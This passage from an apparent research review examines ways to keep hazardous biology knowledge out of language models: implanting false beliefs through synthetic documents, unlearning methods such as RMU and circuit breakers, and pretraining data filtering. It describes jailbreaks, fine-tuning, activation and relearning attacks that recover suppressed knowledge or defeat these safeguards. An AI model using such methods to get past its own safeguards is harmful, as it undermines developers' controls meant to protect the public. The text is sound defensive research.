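P is the probability that the model assigns to a complete answer. A model that only copies frequencies scores exactly 50%, no matter how many forms the errors take.

When the errors were random, the correct answer's share was 59.0% in models with 86 million weights, and 59.4% on a second set of problems. Comparing the correct answer with only the one wrong answer in the data would have given 77.6%, about tripling the apparent margin above 50%. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct answer on the main data and scored well below 50%, partly because very small models assign probability to answers that never appeared in the data.

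When the false answers followed a consistent rule, models of every size failed to prefer the truth. The smallest models preferred the correct answer in 43.5% of comparisons and the largest in 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to length, since the false answers were slightly shorter and shorter answers tend to get higher probabilities. When the answers were of equal length, the models preferred the correct one in 46.7% to 49.3% of comparisons. Similarly, models trained on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had every "France" changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", preferred the true version in 46% to 49% of comparisons.

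When models have no preference for the truth, their answers depend on the proportions of true and false answers in the training data. The models preferred answers from the false rule in 72% of comparisons when those answers made up 60% of the data, and in 90% when they made up 80%. Random errors were much less effective. With four random errors for every correct answer, the correct answer still had a share of 36%, compared with the 20% that copying the frequencies would have given.

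In a further experiment on multiplication, each wrong answer was off by one of ten fixed amounts, and a digit visible in the problem determined which. The errors looked varied, but a model could learn to predict them. The table gives the correct answer's share in larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights.

| Wrong answers in the training data | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
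| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Varied, but predictable from one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

Making the errors predictable lowered the share from about 55% to about 43%. When the choice of error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 48% to 49%. When it depended on all the numbers in a way the models never learned, the share was about the same as for random errors.

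A share below 50% doesn't prove that the models had come to favour the falsehoods. Krestnikov points out that they may just have become less sure of the right answer. In a direct comparison with the wrong answer that fit the pattern, the right answer still got about 65% of the probability in the 474-million-weight models.

One consistent false rule did less well than the truth. It added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. The correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million weights and 62.6% at 3.5 million, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The exception is a problem for anyone planning a cap, because a subtly rewritten paper similarly has a few altered details in an otherwise true text. If the surrounding true text somehow makes a model more likely to learn the true version of those details, subtle rewriting will be weaker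 than the other results imply.

After adopting the new measure, Krestnikov withdrew the bolder claims in the paper's first version: that models of all sizes favor the truth over random errors, that consistent errors do better than chance, and that a more complicated false system does worse against the truth. The evidence for the last claim came from replacing one false rule with two, assigned to problems at random. The right answer's success rate against a single wrong answer then rose from 47% to 79%, but its share of the total hardly changed (47.9% and 47.8%) because the two rules split the false answers' share between them. A developer who wants the model's most probable answer to be wrong should therefore use one false rule rather than several competing ones.

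These models are far smaller than commercial ones. Mathematics is also a special subject because its correct answers follow learnable rules. Those rules may be why correct answers have an advantage over random errors, and the truth about an isolated fact may have no such advantage.

### Building a consistent false world

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe the proof of concept for synthetic document fine-tuning that encouraged O'Brien and colleagues in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. The team first writes a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model extracts the key facts from this description and lists the kinds of document that might mention them, such as textbooks and news articles. It plans and writes many documents of each kind, then revises them to be more realistic and consistent. The team then trains the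 target model on the documents as if they were more pretraining text.

In the main experiments, the team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, on 40,000 documents per claim. The team uses "belief" to mean only that a model behaves consistently with a claim in a wide range of contexts. In this sense, the models came to believe most of what they were taught, including false accounts of recent news. Their belief was weakest for the least plausible claims. A model taught that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when it was shown descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely, it picked the true one.

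Wang and colleagues also tried to suppress hazardous knowledge by teaching models false accounts of four dangerous topics, including a poison and an illegal drug. When jailbroken, the models almost always gave the false version. Another jailbreaking method failed on the original model but worked on the altered ones, which then gave the false version every time. The altered models' score on a standard test of refusing harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.90. The two models taught false chemistry did no worse on college chemistry questions.

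This supports the more plausible half of Rodriguez's proposal, that implanted errors would survive a jailbreak. It doesn't test the half about fine-tuning, which the team lists as future work, along with whether a user could find the truth by cross-checking answers or giving the model search tools. The false accounts also vary in how well they would deceive a person. Few users would believe one model's firebomb recipe, which called for orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint, though a language model may accept it.

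### How deep the beliefs go

A model could repeat a false claim on request without using it for anything else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether implanted claims affect a model's other work, survive a challenge, and look like real knowledge inside the network. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They compared training on synthetic documents with two methods that take less compute, stating the claim in the prompt and editing the weights directly to change single facts.

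One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The team asked models to program a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on synthetic documents usually used the false temperature, as did models that had only read the claim in a prompt. Editing the weights directly had little effect beyond the edited statement.

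In one test, the team told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. Beliefs from prompts often collapsed, but beliefs from documents mostly survived, and some models argued back in defense of the claim. Longer reasoning also made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, sometimes gave the usual advice of 350°F in its reasoning but still answered 450°F. The exception was again claims that contradict basic science, which models often abandoned.

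Slocum and colleagues used truth probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones from a network's internal activity. Ordinary probes classed most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. In a stricter test, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, trained new probes on some of these claims and tested them on the others. The new probes caught most of the falsehoods. They missed only false news: all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

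The stricter probes detected the technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. False virology would also be a technical falsehood, so a model might defend it in conversation and still carry a trace that distinguishes it from real knowledge. The trace need not be disbelief, since the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have detected that instead. But an attacker with the model's weights might be able to exploit even a stylistic trace. Wang and colleagues suggest a more demanding test, in which the implanted claims would have to remain indistinguishable from true ones even after someone fine-tuned the model to tell them apart.

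All these models had learned the truth before they were trained on the falsehood, and that earlier knowledge still affects their answers when later training data contains both. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of finished models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on statements about 52 facts. Some of the statements were false, such as that the capital of France is Marseille or that the fastest animal is the tiger. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. When 50% were false, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time. The figure passed 55% only when at least 90% of the statements were false, and it peaked at about 64% even when every statement was false.

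The models replaced right answers with wrong ones rather than becoming confused, since the share of unclear answers hardly changed. The change usually came suddenly after a long period of stability, so a developer who checked too early could conclude that the false text had no effect. Answers about widely known facts shifted further than answers about specialised ones. A cap needs the reverse, because the hazardous details are specialised. The result is also a little surprising, as one would expect the facts a model has read most often to be the hardest to change.

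### Wrong reasoning

A hazardous project takes skills as well as facts, such as planning an experiment and working out why it failed. Krestnikov trained his models on derivations, which are examples of reasoning, so his results give some idea of how wrong reasoning in the training data affects a skill. He had the models write out solutions to test problems, always choosing the most probable token, and checked the answers with an algebra program. Models with 86 million weights solved 52.8% of the problems when half their training derivations were correct and half contained random errors, but 35.5% when the wrong half followed a false rule. For models with 3.5 million weights, the figures were 31.1% and 20.8%.

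Consistent wrong reasoning did more damage, but a third of the answers were still right. An attacker can check answers to algebra problems and keep the correct ones. Checking a laboratory procedure is slower and more expensive, so the same error rate would be a greater obstacle there.

A model seems to keep a skill it already has when it is later trained on falsehoods. Training on Zhu and Kang's wrong answers left most of their model's existing mathematics intact. The model that solved physics problems with a false law of gravity could still recognise the true law. In both cases the falsehoods came late in training, after the model had learned from ordinary text how to reason.

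A developer could teach a model wrong reasoning from the start of pretraining, but it would be hard to confine that reasoning to dangerous subjects. Working out why a culture of dangerous bacteria died takes much the same reasoning as working out why a yeast culture died. If the model learns bad reasoning only about the bacteria, it may be able to apply the good reasoning it learned from yeast. If the bad reasoning spreads to yeast, the model gets worse at a subject the developer wanted to preserve. False facts are easier to confine, because a false statement about one organism needn't affect what the model knows about another.

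A developer who tests a cap at only one point in training could also mistake a temporary lapse for a missing skill. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested versions of OLMo3-32B, an open model, saved during pretraining. In one test, the prompt contained three solved sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer was not 4. The model solved such problems 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. At 2.19 trillion, it was continuing the sequence instead of doing the arithmetic. The model also switched back and forth between judging claims by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true.

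### The price of consistency

Random errors are easy to make because a program can scramble numbers without any knowledge of the subject, but a model partly ignores them. Consistent falsehoods are harder for the model to ignore, but somebody has to construct them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents for each claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. At that rate, a thousand false claims about virology would take 40 million documents. A developer who put the falsehoods into pretraining and left out the true papers could probably use fewer, since the model would have no earlier knowledge to overcome. In the tests with probes, claims about events after a model's training data ended, which contradicted nothing it had learned, were among the most convincing.

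Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, note that implanting beliefs through synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for every set of facts. To avoid this, they trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, each preceded by a label stating its claim. They then put claims the model had never seen into the label. On simple questions, the model acted on the new claim without mentioning the label 65% of the time after training on 100 claims and 86% of the time after training on 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model.

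When challenged, models gave up these beliefs more easily than beliefs from a separate training run. The beliefs also depend on the label. That suits Sutradhar and Roger's purpose of testing how models behave under false assumptions, but it would make the method useless for a cap, because anyone could remove the label. The experiment shows that a model readily learns to accept a falsehood in one context and not in another. A developer who wants a model to produce false virology in every context would have to vary the documents enough that no such cue remains.

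The falsehoods must also be consistent with related facts. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change, and the description of the false world has to specify whether it does. Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs of background for each claim partly to settle such questions. Virology overlaps with immunology, genetics and ordinary medicine, which the developer wants to keep accurate. Each false claim about virology has to fit the true facts in those fields, or the model may be able to work out the truth from them, as it could with gravity. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated claims, and they acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test larger systems of connected beliefs.

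Consistency can also help an attacker. If every temperature in the false literature is forty degrees too low, a user who discovers this from one known example can correct all the others without changing the model's weights. Unrelated errors can't be corrected this way. The developer would need falsehoods regular enough for the model to learn but too irregular for a user to decode, and Krestnikov's results suggest that this range may be narrow. His models learned a pattern that depended on one digit, but already learned it less well when it depended on two.

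## Does scrambling knowledge after training remove it?

A developer who corrupts training data has to do it before an expensive pretraining run and learns only at the end whether it worked. Unlearning instead scrambles the knowledge after training. The developer collects text about the target domain (the forget set) and harmless text (the retain set), then fine-tunes the finished model to handle the forget set badly and the retain set as before. This is far cheaper, but the model may still contain the original knowledge.

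### Replacing the answers

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Llama2-7b, an open-weight model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter novels. They fine-tuned it on the books themselves but replaced many of the "correct" next tokens. The loss is the ordinary one, applied to a false target:

loss = −log p(replacement token | preceding text)

The difficulty lies in choosing the replacement. A random word after "Harry Potter's two best friends are" would teach the model bad English, so they wanted the word that a model unfamiliar with the books would predict. They estimated it partly by training a copy of the model further on the novels, until it saw Harry Potter everywhere. Tokens whose scores rose in the copy were probably tied to the books, and they marked those down:

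generic score = original score − α × max(0, copy's score − original score)

They also had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 names and phrases with generic substitutes, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch. They put the substitutes into the text, recorded the original model's next-token predictions, and used those predictions as training targets for the unaltered text.

The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the original pretraining. The probability that the model would follow "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 22% to zero, and the model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. None of its scores on seven general benchmarks dropped by more than 2.3 points.

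The forgetting was patchy, though. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) lists questions that the altered model still answered correctly, such as which spell summons objects. Eldan and Russinovich expected textbooks and other non-fiction to be harder to remove. A novel has many invented names that a dictionary can list, whereas virology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary medicine.

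In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tried a cruder version that is closer to the corruption proposal. They wrote out every wrong option for each multiple-choice question as a statement and trained Llama 3 8B on all of them. Accuracy fell less than with the other methods they tried. This fits the earlier evidence that errors have a weak effect when they contradict each other, since the model was learning several incompatible answers to each question.

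### Running the training backwards

Gradient ascent uses the true text and reverses the sign of the loss, so that each step makes the actual next token less probable:

loss = log p(true next token | preceding text)

Developers can also scramble a model's knowledge during pretraining, but most research applies the technique to finished models. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used it to make models forget particular passages, with little or no damage to the general performance of larger models.

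Gradient ascent is harder to control on larger bodies of text because its loss has no minimum, so lowering the probability of the unwanted text always lowers the loss further. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, in a simple classifier, an example the model has already forgotten keeps changing the weights as much as before. In their language-model experiments, performance on everything else soon fell to zero and the output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

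Eldan and Russinovich had rejected the method for a different reason. Most tokens in a novel are predictable from ordinary English. If a character says "My name is" and the next word is "Harry", penalising "Harry" damages the model's ability to complete introductions more than its memory of the plot. And making "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend leads the model to answer "Hermione", another name from the books.

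A common remedy, called gradient difference, adds the normal loss on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues instead changed the part of the loss that does the forgetting:

loss = (2/β) × log[1 + (p/p₀)^β]

Here p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the text, and β is a constant. When p is far below p₀, the loss is close to zero and training nearly stops lowering p. The test used a model that had learned the biographies of 200 invented authors. Methods built on the new loss gave reasonable results when the model had to forget half of the material, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

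The older approach did poorly at removing hazardous biology knowledge. Li and colleagues tested LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with random replacement answers and a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless text. After LLMU was applied, a 7-billion-parameter model lost only four points on WMDP-Bio, but it also lost thirteen points on MMLU and most of its ability to hold a conversation.

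### Scrambling the internal representations

Li and colleagues' own method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), leaves the model's answers alone and corrupts what happens on the way to them. As text passes through a network, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer reads. RMU picks one layer and one random direction u, and then fine-tunes the model on two losses:

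forget loss = average of ‖a_new − c·u‖² over tokens of hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖a_new − a_old‖² over tokens of harmless text

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here a_new and a_old are the activations in the altered and original models, ‖ ‖² is squared distance, and the constant c makes the random target large. The later layers therefore receive a strong, meaningless signal when the text is hazardous, and nearly the same signal as before when it is harmless. The method adjusts only three layers.

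| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B after LLMU | 59.5% | 44.7% | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3% | 72.6% | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B after RMU | 30.7% | 70.6% | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8% | 68.2% | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B after RMU | 34.0% | 67.1% | 8.17 |

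These drops are large, while average performance on other subjects fell only slightly. Some of the unintended loss was close to the target. College biology scores held up, but scores on MMLU's introductory virology questions fell sharply. Li and colleagues attribute this to their retain set, which consisted of Wikipedia articles and didn't specify which virology knowledge to keep. They had also collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, because similar text let the model relearn what it was supposed to lose.

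The low scores are a little suspicious, because a model that knew no biology could still use the test's giveaways, such as the length of the answers, and might be expected to beat 31%. RMU seems to disrupt the model's handling of anything that looks like the target domain, whether or not the answer requires knowledge. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single word from the forget set could make the altered model misbehave, even in a harmless question. For example, a nurse who mentions a virus from the forget set in a question about hand-washing could get nonsense back. The paper compares such words to the triggers of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises the same lack of selectivity and proposes disturbing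 only selected features of the activations.

Li and colleagues had some evidence that the knowledge was inaccessible. Simple classifiers trained on the altered model's activations answered the test questions only slightly better than chance. An automated search jailbroke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, while the altered model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, though they tried only one prompt in each field. They also noted that changing three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

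### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended the idea from hazardous subjects to harmful behaviour in general. Their training examples are harmful answers, often with the request removed, so that the model learns to react to what it is writing, whatever prompt led to it. The main loss is

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(a_new, a_old))

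where cos measures whether two sets of activations point the same way (1 if they do, 0 if they are at right angles). Fine-tuning pushes the altered model's activations on harmful text away from the original ones until they are unrelated, without RMU's fixed random target. A retain loss like RMU's protects harmless text, and its weight grows during training from zero to equal that of the rerouting loss. When the finished model starts on a harmful answer, its activations go astray and the answer breaks off or turns incoherent.

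Zou and colleagues tested an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. On average, it complied 38% of the time before the treatment and 4% afterwards, and its general benchmark scores fell by half a point or less. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) then reached a 100% success rate against these models by modifying an attack on their numerical inputs. Zou and colleagues consider direct access to those inputs unrealistic for an attacker. That is true for a chat service, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access.

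The larger problem for a capability cap is that these tests count harmful answers, and a model that stops mid-sentence may still contain all the knowledge it had before. Circuit breaking is best understood as a stronger form of refusal, and O'Brien and colleagues later used it that way, in addition to data filtering.

### Hidden or absent?

Deeb and Roger precisely define the difference between hiding a fact and removing it. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning removes that date from a model, the final weights should be the same, apart from chance, as they would be if the founding year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the weights after unlearning and the correct answer should be zero. If the weights still differ predictably between the two cases, they contain information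 about the date, even if the model does badly when asked for it.

Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so they devised a test. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Nothing in the new training data reveals the remaining facts, so a model that had lost them could not recover them this way. If the model does recover any, unlearning had only hidden them.

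They scored the results as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% whether the unlearning method was gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5%. The retraining used only 628 questions. The rate somewhat overstates the attack's success because it includes lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge clearly came back.

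In one version of the test, the facts came from different school and university subjects, and the model recovered answers in one subject after retraining on others. All the subjects had gone through the same unlearning, so the result doesn't show that retraining on arbitrary text would work. It suggests that the methods suppress knowledge through something like a shared mechanism, which training on any of the suppressed material can reverse. This is plausible for RMU, which pushes the model's activations on all hazardous text towards the same random vector.

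Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on the retained material fell to the level of guessing, retraining still restored most of the supposedly forgotten dates. They also recovered the facts from a model treated with RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. Recovery may not require retraining. The online post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that altering the internal activations of a model unlearned with RMU substantially raised its WMDP-Bio score. The same approach recovered 64% of the accuracy lost with Zhang and colleagues' loss, but there was no confirmed recovery for gradient difference. Another post, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

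Deeb and Roger got the opposite result with two methods when they fine-tuned a model on invented people's birthdays and then made it unlearn them. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, not much better than guessing. RMU still left most of the birthdays recoverable. They suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to erase. If so, unlearning research that starts by teaching a model fictional facts, as the test with 200 invented authors does, will make the methods look better than they are.

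The same asymmetry supports the worry that teaching false biology to an already trained model would hide its accurate knowledge without removing it. In the wrong-answer experiment, the model had trained on every false option for the facts it was later tested on, yet a few hundred correct answers to other questions were enough to restore its knowledge of those facts.

Work from 2026 still treats relearning as the main obstacle. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that the minor components of a model's representations matter for robustness, and looks for a remedy there. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a way to predict which unlearned models will resist relearning. *K-Bench* (2026) compares thirteen methods in models working as agents. It criticises the methods that change the weights for assuming that a question-and-answer test is enough to show what knowledge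 is left. Other methods leave the weights alone and intervene while the model runs, for example by editing its activations. They do less harm to general ability, but they may suppress only the output, and someone who holds the weights can run the model without them.

### Starting again from a spoiled teacher

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a model that behaves as if it lacks some knowledge has actually lost it. They trained a small model (100 million weights) on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs were almost indistinguishable from those of the English-only model, even on Korean text. But when they trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster.

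They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model. It behaved the same way as the other two but learned Korean as slowly as the model that had never been trained on it. So a model's ability to recover Korean depended on its starting weights, and this difference didn't show in its outputs.

That suggested applying an ordinary unlearning method to a model, then using the result as a teacher for a new, randomly initialised student, which learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for every next token. The student has no access to knowledge that the teacher retains but doesn't show in its outputs. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, aiming to remove Korean from one model and to remove multiplication and division from another while keeping addition and subtraction. The students resisted relearning far better than their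 teachers, and in some cases almost as well as models trained on perfectly filtered data.

The student's robustness depends on the quality of its teacher. The best teacher for arithmetic came from a method that trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the forget set. That teacher's accuracy fell from 87% to 1% on multiplication and division, and from 88% to 80% on addition and subtraction. RMU left 7% of the unwanted skill and only 62% of the wanted one, and its student was less robust.

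Training a student from scratch costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model instead of discarding it, and then repaired it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 returns it to random weights. More damage made the model more resistant but took longer to repair. At the strongest settings, the method matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation and requiring labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

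Needing few labels is less of an advantage than it seems, because O'Brien and colleagues cheaply automated the labelling of an entire pretraining corpus, which Lee and colleagues say is often infeasible. The remaining advantage is a saving of 20% to 40% on a second training run. Lee and colleagues argue that companies often distil their large models into smaller ones anyway, so unlearning first would add little cost. That is a good argument for using the method on the smaller models, but it leaves the large model, presumably the most dangerous, as it was.

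The results on real biology are also much weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Google's Gemma-2-2B with α at only 0.25. The model resisted relearning on WMDP-Bio better than after unlearning alone, but it lost almost five points on MMLU, and competing methods offered a similar trade-off. With α at 0.6, the setting used in most of the toy comparisons, the repaired model did no better than guessing on MMLU. Lee and colleagues attribute this to limited computing power, which let them repair the model on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google had trained it on. The toy models had needed 20% to 35% of their original data, which for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. The explanation is plausible, and a large company could test it.

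The experiment is also relevant to corrupted pretraining, although Lee and colleagues did not set out to study it. During distillation, the student reads Korean documents but learns to predict the teacher's output, which for the best teachers was close to uniform noise. It is in effect a fresh model trained on the real documents with every correct answer scrambled. These students resisted relearning almost as well as a model that had never seen the documents, and Lee and colleagues report none that clearly did better. Scrambled answers therefore produced ignorance, which is more than unlearning achieves on its own, but there was no sign that they made the subject harder to learn later than omitting it would have. Coherent falsehoods might have a different effect, because a uniform target doesn't teach the student anything false.

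## How well does removing the hazardous data work?

A model that has never read about a subject has no knowledge of it for an attacker to recover, whereas unlearning tends to hide knowledge that is still in the model. Corruption therefore has to outperform data filtering, and O'Brien and colleagues trained a family of models that shows how well filtering works.

### Building the filter

Each model has 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text. The last 50 billion, in a stage called annealing, included a larger share of high-quality and specialised documents. One model trained on all the data, and the others trained after a filter had removed documents about dual-use biology. The filtered models trained twice on a little of the remaining text, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Otherwise a filtered model might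 have done worse simply because it had less training.

The filter started with a list of keywords that a language model drew up from the biology documents that accompany WMDP. A simple program searched every training document for these words. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the training data.

The rest could go to a classifier, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned on about 198,000 examples of hazardous biology, ordinary biology and general text. The classifier estimated the probability that a document was hazardous, and the researchers removed any document with an estimate above about 1%.

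The strong filter deleted every document with two or more keywords, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the annealing documents. The weak filter applied the same rule to the web documents but used the classifier in the annealing stage, where it removed 5.0% of the documents.

Most of the deleted text was probably harmless. In another version of the filter, O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier in both stages with a cut-off of 50%, and it removed only 0.9% of the web documents. By that measure, about eight in nine of the web documents that the keyword rule deleted were probably harmless.

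Filtering added little to the cost. O'Brien and colleagues estimate the computation for training as

operations = 8.32 × number of weights × number of tokens

which comes to 3.14 × 10²² for one model. Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the text took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% as many. About half of that went into generating synthetic data, which a developer could reuse for the next model. The work of filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model, so for a larger model trained on the same text it would be an even smaller fraction of the total.

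### What the filtered models knew

The table shows accuracy before any attack. Guessing scores 25% on both biology tests.

| Filter | WMDP-Bio, robust multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, fill-in | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

On the fill-in questions, filtering brought the models down to about the 25% expected from guessing. There were 1,076 questions, so chance alone can easily move a score by a point or more. Neither filtered model was clearly above 25%, and the differences between the two filters are too small to mean much.

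The multiple-choice scores fell less, to nine or ten points above chance. Weak clues to the answers may remain even in the robust set. A model that knows some ordinary biology may also be able to rule out wrong options. Some hazardous knowledge may have slipped through the filter, though the fill-in scores would then probably be higher.

Filtering hardly changed general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by less than two points, and the weak filter lowered it by almost nothing. The weak filter raised the general average by 1.8 points, but nearly all of that gain came from a single test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

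### Attacks on the weights

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering the data with applying circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. They also tested circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the activations to draw out the unwanted knowledge and trains the model to withhold it anyway.

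Before any tampering, the methods performed about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on fill-in questions. Circuit breaking also held up better when the prompt contained sixteen solved examples. Filtering did better on average against an automated search for text that would raise the model's score when placed before any question.

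When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores stayed the same. A company could therefore accidentally undo the circuit-breaking safeguard by fine-tuning a model on its own documents.

The deliberate attack fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology papers for 10,000 steps, or two passes through the papers. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times, twice adjusting all the weights and twice adjusting only a small set of added ones, which takes less computation. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

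Filtering did worse than circuit breaking in only one of the tampering tests, in which the attacker added an optimised disturbance to the activations without changing the weights. This attack worked surprisingly well against filtered models on multiple-choice questions but failed on fill-in questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suspect that the models learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests and that the attack did not uncover any biology knowledge.

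The fine-tuning attack was a demanding one because it trained on the same collection of papers that the WMDP questions come from. As a check, O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned on 80,000 of the documents their own filter had removed, choosing those the classifier rated most hazardous. For the same number of tokens, these raised the scores less than the WMDP papers did. They acknowledge that an attacker who had everything the filter removed would probably do better.

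The attack was still small, using less than a thousandth as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues rely on the difficulty of collecting good data to prevent a longer attack, but such data isn't hard to collect for some kinds of model.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from sequences of words. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models markedly worse at predicting the properties of those proteins, while largely preserving their performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning on sequences from the missing viral families restored the lost performance, and the computing time cost only about $80 even for the largest model they tested.

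The data may partly explain why this result differs from O'Brien and colleagues'. A protein model needs only the sequences, and an attacker who has them can use them as they are. To teach a language model virology, an attacker first has to find and select thousands of suitable papers.

The $80 figure matters because developers already depend on this safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues give two examples. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they could release a model's weights.

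### When the prompt supplies the answer

Filtering does little to stop a model from using what it reads in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write questions about 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did badly without the abstracts, but when given them, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well.

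Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model closed this gap. The combined model mostly failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking reacts to hazardous text wherever it comes from. It also resisted the other attacks better than models with either method alone. But no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it first and then supplied the abstract.

The combination is a real improvement for a company that keeps its weights secret, because its customers may be unable to run that attack. It helps much less with an open-weight model, because fine-tuning removes the only part of the defence that works against supplied text.

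Corruption would have an advantage here if, as Rodriguez hopes, a model kept its false beliefs even with a true abstract in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also trained two models on the strongly filtered data with corrupted papers added.

### Filtering in company models

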